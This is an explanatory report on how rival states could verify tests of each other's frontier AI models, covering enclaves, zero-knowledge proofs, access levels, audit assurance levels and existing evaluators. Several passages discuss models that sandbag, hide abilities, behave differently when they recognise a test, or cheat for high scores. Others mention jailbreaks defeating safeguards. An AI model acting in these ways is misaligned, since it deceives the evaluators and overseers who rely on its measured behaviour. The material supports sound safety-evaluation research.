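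Microsoft has let governments read the source code of Windows since 2003, and both Russia and China joined the programme that year. It later opened viewing centres in Brussels, Singapore, Beijing and elsewhere, and the Russian security company Kaspersky followed with its own. Visitors to Microsoft's centres read the code on the company's computers and can't take copies away. This protects the code but limits what visitors can find. At 1,000 lines an hour, 50 million lines would take one person 25 working years. China barred Windows 8 from central government purchases in 2014, after more than a decade of access to Windows code.

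### From warheads and source code to weights

A and B could most directly copy the procedures for handling equipment. They could agree on the design of a test computer, obtain several identical ones, and let B choose at random which to use and which to take apart. A would keep or destroy any part that had stored the weights.

Keeping the equipment simple would be much harder with AI. The British-Norwegian barrier was a light, battery-powered box with a single function, whereas one of Nvidia's Blackwell AI processors has 208 billion transistors, too many for an inspector to check individually. Baker and colleagues propose small computing clusters that both sides can physically guard, but they expect that cheats could get around hardware-based checks until engineers make substantial progress. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design that uses repeated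 computations, cross-checked results and physical monitoring so that neither side has to trust any digital part.

Weights are in one way easier to protect than a warhead design. Ten yes-or-no answers might reveal a plutonium mass, but 1,000 such answers contain only 125 bytes of information, and a frontier model's weights can fill hundreds of gigabytes. A could therefore release many more results than a nuclear host could and still protect its weights, although the results might reveal military abilities or gaps in its safeguards.

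A red or green light would be a poor tool for finding out what a model can do, though, because testers have to see a model's answers to decide what to try next. Software or trusted people would have to do the testing inside the barrier.

Comparing two models is far easier than comparing two warheads. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file, changes if even one digit of the file changes. B could compare the hashes of two sets of weights without seeing either set. But matching hashes would not show that A had submitted its most capable model, just as a match between two warheads would not show that either was real. B would also have to verify that the model tested was the one in use.

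Experts can't learn as much from reading a model's weights as from reading source code. Huawei's reviewers could find bad engineering by reading its code, but nobody can reliably tell from a model's weights whether it could help someone make a pathogen. Showing B's experts the weights in a viewing room would expose the weights to theft and teach the experts very little. They could learn more from A's training records, or from the ordinary software that applies a model's safeguards. With that software, they would face the same problem as Huawei's reviewers, who had to match the code they read to the program in use.

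Huawei and Microsoft also opened their code to review because they wanted foreign customers. A's companies may have no customers in B to lose. A's main reason to accept such a review would then be the right to review B's models in return.

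## How could a model be tested without being copied?

Any test of A's model brings together the developer's secrets (its weights, code and training methods) and the evaluator's (its questions, marking scheme and sometimes its elicitation techniques).

Test questions leak easily. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong signs that about half of 31 models had been trained on leaked questions. A leak normally raises a model's score, but on a test of dangerous abilities a developer would want a low score. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a developer who knew the tasks could train a model to do badly on them.

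### How much access the testers need

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define that word. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) proposed three levels of access.

| Level | What testers can do | What they can find out |
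|---|---|---|
| Access Level 1 | Send prompts and read answers, including from a version without refusals and with the safety filters off | Whether the model helps with a dangerous task when somebody simply asks |
| Access Level 2 | Also train the model on their own data, change its settings and see how likely it was to choose other words | How much more a determined user could get out of it |
| Access Level 3 | Also read and alter the model's internal states while it runs | Whether it may be hiding an ability |

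At Access Level 1, getting a dangerous answer is good evidence that a model is dangerous, but failing to get one is only weak evidence that it is safe, because testers can try only a tiny share of possible prompts. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts on average, a tester who asks 1,000 times still has a 37 per cent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of never seeing one. At Access Level 2, the tester can often read the probability of a short answer directly. Training the model further also gives a better estimate of the most it can do.

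Access Level 3 could help testers who suspect sandbagging, since a model's internal states may show knowledge that is missing from its answers. Charnock and colleagues found no case in which outside evaluators had tried this on a developer's closed model.

Giving an evaluator more access also exposes more of the model. Researchers have worked out details of a model's architecture from word probabilities alone, and someone who can see internal states may be able to reconstruct some of the weights. Charnock and colleagues think that companies could safely offer Access Level 2 today, with controlled interfaces and non-disclosure agreements. That is reasonable when the company and the evaluator are under the same courts, but a non-disclosure agreement would not deter B's intelligence service.

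A and B would probably need at least Access Level 2 to check a limit on help with biological weapons, because terrorists who obtained the weights could also train the model further. The testers would also need time. Under the Code of Practice, 20 working days is considered enough for most evaluations, but outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, had about a week.

### Three ways to let testers in

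The simplest arrangement is remote access. A keeps the weights on its own servers and gives the evaluator a private interface. The evaluator sends prompts over the internet, A's servers return the model's answers, and the evaluator grades them at its own site. A can also let the evaluator train the model or read some internal states through the same interface without giving it the weights.

Remote access protects the weights fairly well but exposes the questions, because every prompt reaches A's machines in readable form. A can promise not to keep the prompts, but the evaluator can't check whether A does so, and it also can't tell which model produced the answers.

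Testers could instead visit A's site. A would screen them, take their phones, escort them and give them accounts that expire when they leave. After watching A's engineers load the weights, the testers could run their tests and change their plans after each answer. Scher and Thiergart suggest inspectors as a fallback where secure hardware isn't available, but note that it is hard to give them enough access without creating a security risk. A would still see the questions, because the testers would type them into A's computers. Testers couldn't memorise hundreds of gigabytes of weights, but they could easily remember a prompt that defeats A's safeguards.

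A third option is a data centre that both sides guard. Baker and colleagues describe a "trusted cluster", which could work as follows:

1. The evaluator supplies the computers, installs them in an inner room and makes sure nobody tampers with them.
2. A controls the space around that room. It shields the room against radio signals, monitors every cable and searches people on their way out.
3. A brings in the weights, and the evaluator brings in the questions.
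4. The evaluator's staff run the tests under A's supervision.
5. A checks that only the agreed amount of information leaves.

This arrangement eases the problem faced by the designers of warhead instruments. A doesn't have to prove that the evaluator's computers contain no hidden transmitter, because A controls every way out of the room. Testers could also have deep access and adapt their methods as they went. But what they remembered would still be a risk, and it might be hard to show that A had brought the right model. Baker and colleagues list building such clusters among the work still to do.

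### A test inside a sealed processor

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected part of a processor that runs code in isolation and can attest which code it ran. The chip signs these attestations using secret numbers that the manufacturer built into it, and anyone can check the signatures against certificates the manufacturer publishes. The chip also encrypts the enclave's memory with a temporary key, so the computer's owner can't read it.

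Suppose the evaluator has written 1,000 secret questions about the steps of a harmless stand-in procedure. A and B have agreed that a model is over the limit if it answers 700 or more correctly. The following sequence combines the method of Trask and colleagues with the one that Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed:

1. A and the evaluator agree on the program that will run the test. Both read it to make sure that it releases only the verdict, and each calculates its hash.
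2. An operator starts the enclave. The operator can switch the machine off but has no other special power over the test.
3. The chip signs a report that contains the hash of the software it has loaded and a new public key for encrypting messages to the enclave.
4. A and the evaluator each check the signature and compare the hash with their own. If anything differs, they stop.
5. A uses the public key to encrypt the weights and sends them in. The evaluator does the same with the questions and the marking scheme.
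6. The program decrypts both inside the enclave, calculates their hashes, puts the questions to the model and marks the answers. The model gets 640 right.
7. The enclave signs a statement that links the hash of the weights and the hash of the test to the verdict "below the limit". The evaluator publishes the statement, and the enclave shuts down and erases its memory.

B can then check the signature without seeing the weights, the questions or the score. A has not seen the questions, and the evaluator has not seen the weights or any of the answers.

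Each side may also want to keep some of its code secret, which makes the first step harder. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code. The enclave then confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

This method suits a fixed list of questions better than elicitation, in which testers have to see the answers as they go. Scher and Thiergart suggest the two states could jointly build an AI system to do the testing inside the enclave and report only the result. Both states would have to trust the system to be competent and hard to manipulate, including by the model it was testing. An uplift study can't take place entirely inside a processor, because its participants work in a laboratory and have to read the model's advice.

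### What the pilots have shown

The first pilots were very small. In 2024, OpenMined, which makes software for private data analysis, worked with the British institute and Anthropic to test GPT-2, an old and weak model, on five rows of a biology dataset.

Schnabl and colleagues then built a fuller prototype on Amazon's enclaves, which had no graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that normally run AI models. They tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), using 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks. Processing 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, cost $5.80 in the enclave. That was 2.2 times the $2.61 it cost on a similar machine without the enclave and about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on a GPU. The gap between the enclave and the GPU was mostly due to the enclave's lack of GPUs.

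By 2026 that obstacle was largely gone. Trask and colleagues, most of whom work at Google or OpenMined, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave that included an Nvidia H100 GPU. Staff of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) supplied prompts on biological and chemical weapons, among other hazards, from the unused reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own private prompts, so a foreign government body tested an American company's closed model without handing over its prompts.

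Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at under 5 per cent, but they took that figure from a 2023 Nvidia article rather than measuring it. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites measurements on an H100 in which processing speed fell by 2.9 per cent with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.4 per cent with one. Either loss would be trivial for an arms control agreement. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review now cause most of the delay.

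The pilot was still far from a test between rivals. AVERI went ahead knowing that it could not inspect or restrict all of Google's proprietary code, because adapting it would have taken too much engineering. Google also owned the model, ran the computers and provided the service that verified the enclave's signed report. AVERI could accept relying so heavily on one company, but B could hardly rely on A that way. AVERI's staff also read the model's answers, so the enclave released much more than a verdict. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite fits on one GPU, whereas the largest models need many machines working together, a setup that Trask and colleagues have not yet tried.

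### Is the released model the one that passed?

The signed statement links the verdict to the hash of one set of weights. To show that it released the same model, A could run its public service in enclaves too. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, each enclave hashes the weights it receives and runs them only if the hash matches a published test result. It then signs every answer, so any customer, including B's scientists, could check that the answer came from the tested model. This would cover only the service they used, and A could still run another model in private.

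Developers often modify a model between outside testing and release. This changes the hash, so A might fail the check even if it is honest. Scher and Thiergart suggest a tamper-proof record of every change, which could show that the released model differs only slightly from the tested one. But a small amount of extra training can remove safeguards, so B might reasonably insist on a new test for every new hash.

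Compression causes a similar problem. If a model is too big for the enclave, Schnabl and colleagues let the enclave make a smaller version and sign a statement linking the hashes of the two versions. The statement proves where the smaller version came from, but not that it is equally capable. In their prototype, the compressed Llama answered 51.4 per cent of questions correctly on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9 per cent for the full version, though the two also ran with different context sizes. If the maximum allowed score were 70 per cent, a gap of that size could let a model pass when the full version would have failed.

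A model's behaviour also depends on hidden instructions the developer adds to each conversation and on the settings for choosing words. Song therefore proposes that a developer publish a single code covering the weights, instructions and settings. If the agreement required safety filters, B would want the code to cover those too.

None of these checks shows where the tested weights came from. Scher and Thiergart suggest verifying this by re-running parts of A's recorded training and checking that they lead to the weights A submitted.

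### Proving a result without special hardware

An enclave is only as reliable as the chip and its manufacturer. A zero-knowledge proof, the cryptographic idea behind the warhead comparison, avoids that weakness because it relies on mathematics alone. South, Camuto and colleagues used such proofs in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) to confirm that a model with secret weights had achieved a stated score on public test data.

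The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties the developer to specific weights without revealing them. The developer then runs the test and writes the computation as a large set of equations. The verifier uses a technique called sumcheck instead of checking each equation, sending random challenges that a false total would almost certainly fail. Each round halves the remaining problem, so a sum with about a million terms (2²⁰) takes 20 rounds (Xia, Xu and Wang, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, 2026).

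Checking a proof is quick, but producing one has been very slow. The table gives figures for four systems. Xia and colleagues report the first, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports the second for the operations it covers, and Solberg reports the last two in *Sable* (2026). The systems ran on different hardware and prove somewhat different things, so the times are only roughly comparable.

| System | Size of model | Proving time per token | Hides the weights? |
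|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 0.39 seconds | Yes |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | 13 billion | 0.26 seconds | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | 0.023 seconds | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 0.009 seconds | Yes |

Sable still takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a computation as to run it. Song puts FlashProve, which Anthropic built, at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary system needs to read the same text. But evaluations involve far less text than a public service does. Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents, so proofs for 1,000 questions of that length would cost $64 and take one GPU about 26 hours. That is cheap for a treaty, but A could not safely use Sable itself, because each proof reveals a little about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights.

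Further training, which Access Level 2 requires, is much harder to prove. Xia and colleagues report that proving each training step takes 122 to 249 seconds for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving a modest run of 1,000 steps would take 34 to 69 hours.

Most of these systems also prove the behaviour of a slightly different copy of the model, because the proofs need exact whole-number arithmetic and AI models normally run on rounded decimals. In Solberg's test, the whole-number copy's preferred next token matched the original's 86.3 per cent of the time. For two other models, the copies' scores on two standard benchmarks stayed within two percentage points of the originals', a gap that would matter only in a close case. Song proposes checking random samples of the original computation instead. But with the default settings,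 a developer could falsify just under half of the work and still pass. Song designed those settings to catch companies that save money by running a cheaper model, and a rival state would want much stricter ones.

The bigger drawback for A and B is that A sees every question, because it has to run the model and produce the proof itself. The evaluator could make A publish its commitment first and only then reveal the questions. That would stop A from changing the model to suit the test, but A could still prepare its next model for those questions, so the evaluator would need new ones each time. The evaluator might also refuse to reveal its most sensitive questions about weapons. Secret tests are therefore better run in an enclave, with zero-knowledge proofs used for tests that both sides are willing to disclose.

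### Whether rivals could rely on the hardware

In 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged the enclave method for comparing models to be "mostly solved in principle", with some engineering left to do. They were much less sure that existing chips could withstand an attack by a state. Nvidia had not designed its enclaves to resist advanced physical attacks, and AI chips had not had the long real-world testing needed to justify confidence in them. If the chips' flaws could not be repaired, secure evaluations might be several years away. The 2026 pilot shows that the engineering has advanced, but it did not test whether the hardware could withstand an attack.

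Baker and colleagues are also doubtful. They report that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind. Manufacturers often can't fix a flaw in a chip after it leaves the factory, and they have commercial reasons to put speed before security. In Baker and colleagues' example, replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion. An evaluator would spend far less to replace its test machines, because it needs only enough chips to run one model at a time. The large replacement cost would come from checking the released model on all of A's servers.

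The manufacturer's nationality also matters. Nvidia, Intel and AMD are American, and Chinese officials would have to ask whether Washington could make those companies forge a certificate. American officials would have the same worry about Huawei, which has also worked on enclaves for AI chips.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makes of chip. This makes false results less likely but leaks of the model's weights more likely. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a hostile state has broken each of two makes, independently of the other. The chance that it can forge matching results falls to 1 per cent, because it must have broken both makes, but the chance that it can steal the weights rises to 19 per cent, because breaking either one is enough.

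The evaluator could reduce the risk of theft by putting the enclaves inside a trusted cluster, because a spy who extracted the weights from a faulty chip would still have to get them past A's guards. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes another possibility, a separate security device for AI chips that would reveal only the final result of a test to each side. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version of the device in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

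Baker and colleagues' answer is to combine six largely independent layers:

- security features inside AI chips, including enclaves;
- devices that record samples of the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure such things as power use, to reveal computing that A has not declared;
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers;
- interviews with the people who build and run the models;
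- ordinary intelligence work.

For evaluations in particular, they suggest repeating a test on separate, physically guarded chips, perhaps with different questions.

Their layers are less independent in practice than the list implies, because most of the technical ones can't yet stop a determined state. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need much less preparation, so any agreement in the next few years would depend heavily on what people disclose. An engineer might reveal that A had tested one model and released another, but that would not help B decide whether a model that scored 690 out of 1,000 was really below the limit.

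## Could a state that wanted to cheat still pass the tests?

Even if A submits the right model and nobody tampers with the equipment, the evaluator may not find out what the model can do. Tests give only a lower bound on ability, because a model that fails a task might still complete it for a more skilled or more patient user. If the evaluator stops too soon, A could get a misleading pass without faking anything.

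Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026 it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. The model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, so testers who ran it once or twice could easily have missed this ability.

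The model never completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* says this doesn't necessarily show the model is bad at attacking industrial systems, because the model got stuck on the range's ordinary office IT systems. A newer version of the model later completed both ranges.

### How much depends on the testers' effort

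That later success comes from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), which studies how scores change when testers let a model work for longer. The researchers, most of them at AISI, gave six models up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks. Each model attempted each task ten times, with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, far more than testers usually allow.

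The extra budget raised scores a lot on some benchmarks and barely at all on others. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. Going from 64,000 to 5 million added 11.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields. On a set of medical questions, an even larger increase added only 0.3 points. Letting the model answer repeatedly on Humanity's Last Exam added 25.2 points if the testers told it whether each answer was right, and 9.3 if they didn't.

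McFadyen and colleagues also looked at earlier results from 71 short hacking tasks. All ten models were still improving when they reached the 50-million-token limit. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that increasing the number of tokens from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59 per cent and required no special skill from the person running the model.

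None of these benchmarks measures help with biological weapons, so they don't show how far a test of A's model would fall short. They suggest that A and B would have to agree on the budget and feedback as well as the questions. A fixed budget would also go out of date, because newer models tend to make better use of a large budget.

Testers sometimes choose a low token budget on purpose. In one series of tests, AISI capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens to compare models on the same scale, and acknowledged that the cap understated what the models could do. Comparable scores would make it easier to treat A and B alike, but B also needs to know the most that A's model can do.

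Identical tests can still put one side at a disadvantage. AISI has tested open-weight models, which anyone can download, including China's GLM-5.2. According to The Decoder, AISI said its results might slightly underestimate these models because nobody had tuned them for the tests. Rivals could see even a slight difference like this as favouritism.

### Breaking into Zero Energy

AISI and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months preparing a harder range called Zero Energy. It simulates a company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and the earlier GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The institute's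 chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that his team had expected the range to hold for much longer.

The models worked without human help, but the conditions favoured them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe the versions the public uses. The network also had no active defenders, and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start.

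In a dispute between rivals, A would argue that its model got in only because of the set-up error. The evaluator could answer only by correcting the error and rerunning the test. So a finding that a model is dangerous also needs careful checking, especially since a model can sometimes get a high score by cheating.

The time allowed for each run also affects the results. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. If the testers had stopped every run after 40 hours, at least 6 of GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes would have counted as failures.

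### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 records of AI systems being tested from 333 records of AI systems in real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three leading companies did better than its predecessors.

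Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they notice unprompted or act on it. But recognition has already interfered with at least one real assessment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on whether a frontier model tended to behave as its developer intended, because the model so often said that it was being tested.

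A model's ability to recognize that it is being tested probably undermines tests of how it tends to behave more than tests of what it can do. A model can easily act more cautiously while someone is watching. It can also hide an ability, but it can't demonstrate one it lacks unless it finds a way to cheat. For A and B, recognition would therefore matter most when the evaluator checked whether A's model refused dangerous requests.

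### Abilities that somebody has hidden

A could also train its model to hide an ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), testers could not reliably identify the models that another team had trained to underperform. Further training consistently brought out those models' full ability, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score after training doesn't prove cheating.

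A and B could avoid arguing about intent by agreeing to count only the score after further training. The evaluator would then measure how capable the model became, without having to determine whether A had hidden anything. This is another reason to insist on Access Level 2, which allows such training. However, the experiment involved only five models, and a state could put much more effort into hiding an ability than a research team did.

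### What the evaluator never sees

A company rarely has just one model. It may keep earlier versions, research models for its own staff and special versions for particular customers, and any of these may be more dangerous than the one it submits. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call it an "abstraction error" when auditors examine part of a company correctly but then draw conclusions from it about the whole company.

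The tested model can also become more dangerous without any change to its weights if its developer connects it to new tools, relaxes a filter or lets it work longer on each task. Brundage and colleagues therefore want an audit's findings to lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold. The evaluator never tests models that A does not declare.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make clear how much an audit can establish. They say their cost estimates are very uncertain.

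| Level | What the auditors get | What they may still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Typically a few weeks with one system, which they query through an interface, and a few internal documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; anything the company hides on purpose | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months with one or more systems, partial access to their inner workings, internal records and staff interviews | Long-running concealment; undisclosed training | $1 million or more |
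| AAL-3, high | Years of monitoring, full access to every model and the authority to examine anything | Compromised monitoring or hardware; collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous verification, tamper-evident records across all systems and short-notice inspections | Evasion methods that even well-funded designers don't know about | Several million dollars a year |

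The levels differ most in how far the auditors trust the company. At AAL-1 they take its statements largely at face value. At AAL-2 they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, but assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. At AAL-3 they look for deception, but assume that the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. B would be very sceptical, and Brundage and colleagues write that such a party still wouldn't rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high.

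AAL-4 assumes that the company has ample resources and will exploit any chance to cheat. Several independently chosen audit teams, which share no tools or suppliers, check the same facts. They dismantle samples of the hardware to look for tampering, make regular unannounced visits and try to defeat their own verification system. Employees can earn rewards for reporting undeclared computing. The paper calls this "treaty-grade" assurance and suggests that the United States and China might need it to verify shared safety standards.

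In January 2026 the authors considered AAL-1 achievable, AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They thought AAL-4 might be ready by late 2027 if large investments began soon. Several of them work for organisations that test AI models, so they have some interest in greater demand for audits, but their timetable does not oversell what audits can do. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra for four days in November, which is much closer to AAL-1 than to what two rivals would need.

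To reach AAL-4, A would have to give several teams it hadn't chosen access to its models, data centres and staff. States have refused inspections before because they required this kind of openness. Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since several million dollars a year is little compared with the hundreds of millions that a leading model costs to develop.

### Which claims two rivals could settle

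An evaluator can show that a model exceeds a limit by getting it to do so once, under conditions that both sides accept. To show that the model is safe, the evaluator would have to rule out every prompt, tool, budget and later modification that might make it dangerous, and no finite set of tests can do that. Even a developer with unlimited access can remain unsure. After preliminary tests of its forthcoming Astra model, OpenAI said only that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached Critical, the company's highest level of cyber risk. AISI later supported that rating with a demonstration, its break-ins at Zero Energy.

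Demonstrations are most convincing when anyone can see whether the model succeeded. When a model takes control of a simulated network, the result is plain to see, and A's own engineers could repeat the run. Help with biological weapons is harder to demonstrate because an uplift study can be inconclusive, as in the earlier example. So A and B might find a limit on hacking easier to enforce than the biological limit they chose, though both governments may want to keep their hacking abilities.

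The evaluator could still give B a useful negative result by saying exactly what it had tried. It might report that skilled testers spent four weeks on the model, trained it further and allowed 100 million tokens per attempt without pushing it over the limit. B could then judge whether terrorists were likely to get further with the model. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a range of budgets. If the score was still climbing at the largest budget, B would know that the testers hadn't reached the model's full ability.

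The two states could also leave a safety margin. In the earlier enclave example, A's model scored 640 out of 1,000 against a limit of 700. If a much larger effort might add 12 percentage points, as it did on two of the benchmarks, the true score could be 760. To allow for this, the agreement would set the limit for the ordinary test at 580, which A's model would exceed. B would be safer, but A would have to add safeguards to some models that didn't need them.

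### Whether imperfect tests can still deter

A test doesn't have to catch every violation to discourage cheating. In the earlier example based on Coe and Vaynman's model, catching a third of attempts could be enough. Several weak tests could together reach that rate. If each test has a 30 per cent chance of exposing a hidden ability, five independent tests have an 83 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance would be lower if the tests shared questions or methods.

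Unannounced tests would make deception harder to sustain. A could prepare carefully for one scheduled fortnight, but if a test could come at any time, it would have to keep up the deception all year, and more of its staff would probably have to know. If 50 people knew, and each independently had a 2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one did. The real chance could be much lower, because fear of prison might keep all of them silent. A could also refuse a surprise test, but Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors count an unjustified refusal against the company.

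This is a good argument for testing often and collecting other evidence, even while AAL-4 remains out of reach. But it applies only to deliberate cheating. If A's own engineers haven't discovered what their model can do, A has nothing to hide, so the threat of exposure can't influence it. B would then depend entirely on the evaluator's skill.

Repeated testing may also find a violation too late. Five tests spread over a year might expose a dangerous ability months after A released the model, and if A had published the weights, it could not recall the copies.

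## Why does neither rival accept the evaluators that exist now?

Several organisations already test frontier models, and a few have examined both American and Chinese ones. If one of them offered to evaluate one rival's model for the other, both governments would ask who funds it, where its staff come from and who can deny it access.

| Evaluator | Who pays | Who works there | How it gets to test a model |
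|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), United States | The US government, $10 million a year | Government staff | Voluntary agreements with American companies; downloads of open-weight models |
| AI Security Institute (AISI), Britain | The British government, about eight times as much | Government staff, many of them from AI companies and universities | Voluntary cooperation from companies; downloads |
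| METR, California | Donors | Researchers, some of them from AI companies | Companies' invitations; downloads |
| Apollo Research, London | Grants and commercial work | Researchers | Companies' invitations |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Mainly the Chinese state | Researchers who also build models | Public access; downloads |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Probably its member companies | Not yet settled | Its members' consent |

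CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. The government recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most of its published tests carry the older name. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and had just signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026).

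Beijing would probably reject CAISSI because of its mandate alone. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre assesses "adversary" systems, looks for back doors in them, develops methods with the Defense Department and intelligence agencies, and helps ensure American dominance of international standards.

The centre is not very independent of its own government either. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a director appointed in April 2026 lost the job within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The centre's officials now report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear the government could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, while others hope being closer to the president will bring more money. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to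 move to White House* (2026) describes a plan to move three senior officials to the White House. In the same month, President Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of coordinating AI policy.

AISI has a bigger budget and publishes more steadily, but Britain is a close American ally. The National Cyber Security Centre, which reviewed the design of AISI's hardest cyber range, is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. AISI also needs the companies' goodwill. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says AISI found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested and works with the companies to strengthen them.

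METR and Apollo Research are private organizations, so no government gives them orders. METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, does not charge companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. Apollo studies whether models deceive people. In 2025 it advised Anthropic against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic published the advice. This shows that a tester that depends on a company's invitation can still criticize its model, but Anthropic could have invited a different tester the next time.

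The planned standards authority would have the same weakness to a greater degree. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch it by early 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). It would set standards for pre-release tests and certify outside auditors. It is modeled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA answers to a federal regulator, but the three companies plan to do without government oversight, after a proposal for a federally supervised body stalled. China would see the authority as an American industry club. American officials might accept its tests of American models, but it would have no access to unreleased Chinese ones.

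### American tests of Chinese models

CAISI's reports on Chinese models are the clearest example of one rival judging the other. The first, published in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of them CAISI's own. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model solved over 20 per cent more software and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also echoed four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

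Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and announced that "American AI dominates". The measurements may well have been sound, but anyone in Beijing who read the announcement could see that the official in charge of the evaluator wanted American AI to win.

Later reports were drier in tone. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, and CAISI (2026) concluded that it was about eight months behind the leading American models. To get that figure, CAISI used item response theory, a method from school examinations that estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together. The chance p that a model solves a task is

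p = σ(θ − δ)

where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is a curve that turns the difference into a probability, with 50 per cent when the two are equal. On the published scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would therefore have odds of about 14 to 1, or a 93 per cent chance.

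The size of the gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by an average of 2 percentage points on three mathematics benchmarks, but by an average of 35 points on tests of hacking, abstract reasoning and rewriting programs in another language. In its own report, DeepSeek used other benchmarks and rated V4 level with American models only two months old.

DeepSeek may have picked flattering benchmarks, or its V4 model may have seen some of the public questions in training. CAISI committed to its tests beforehand, so it did not pick the ones on which V4 did badly. Its program-rewriting test is private, which prevents developers from training a model on the questions but also prevents DeepSeek from checking the test. DeepSeek also had no say in CAISI's decision to weight its five subject areas equally.

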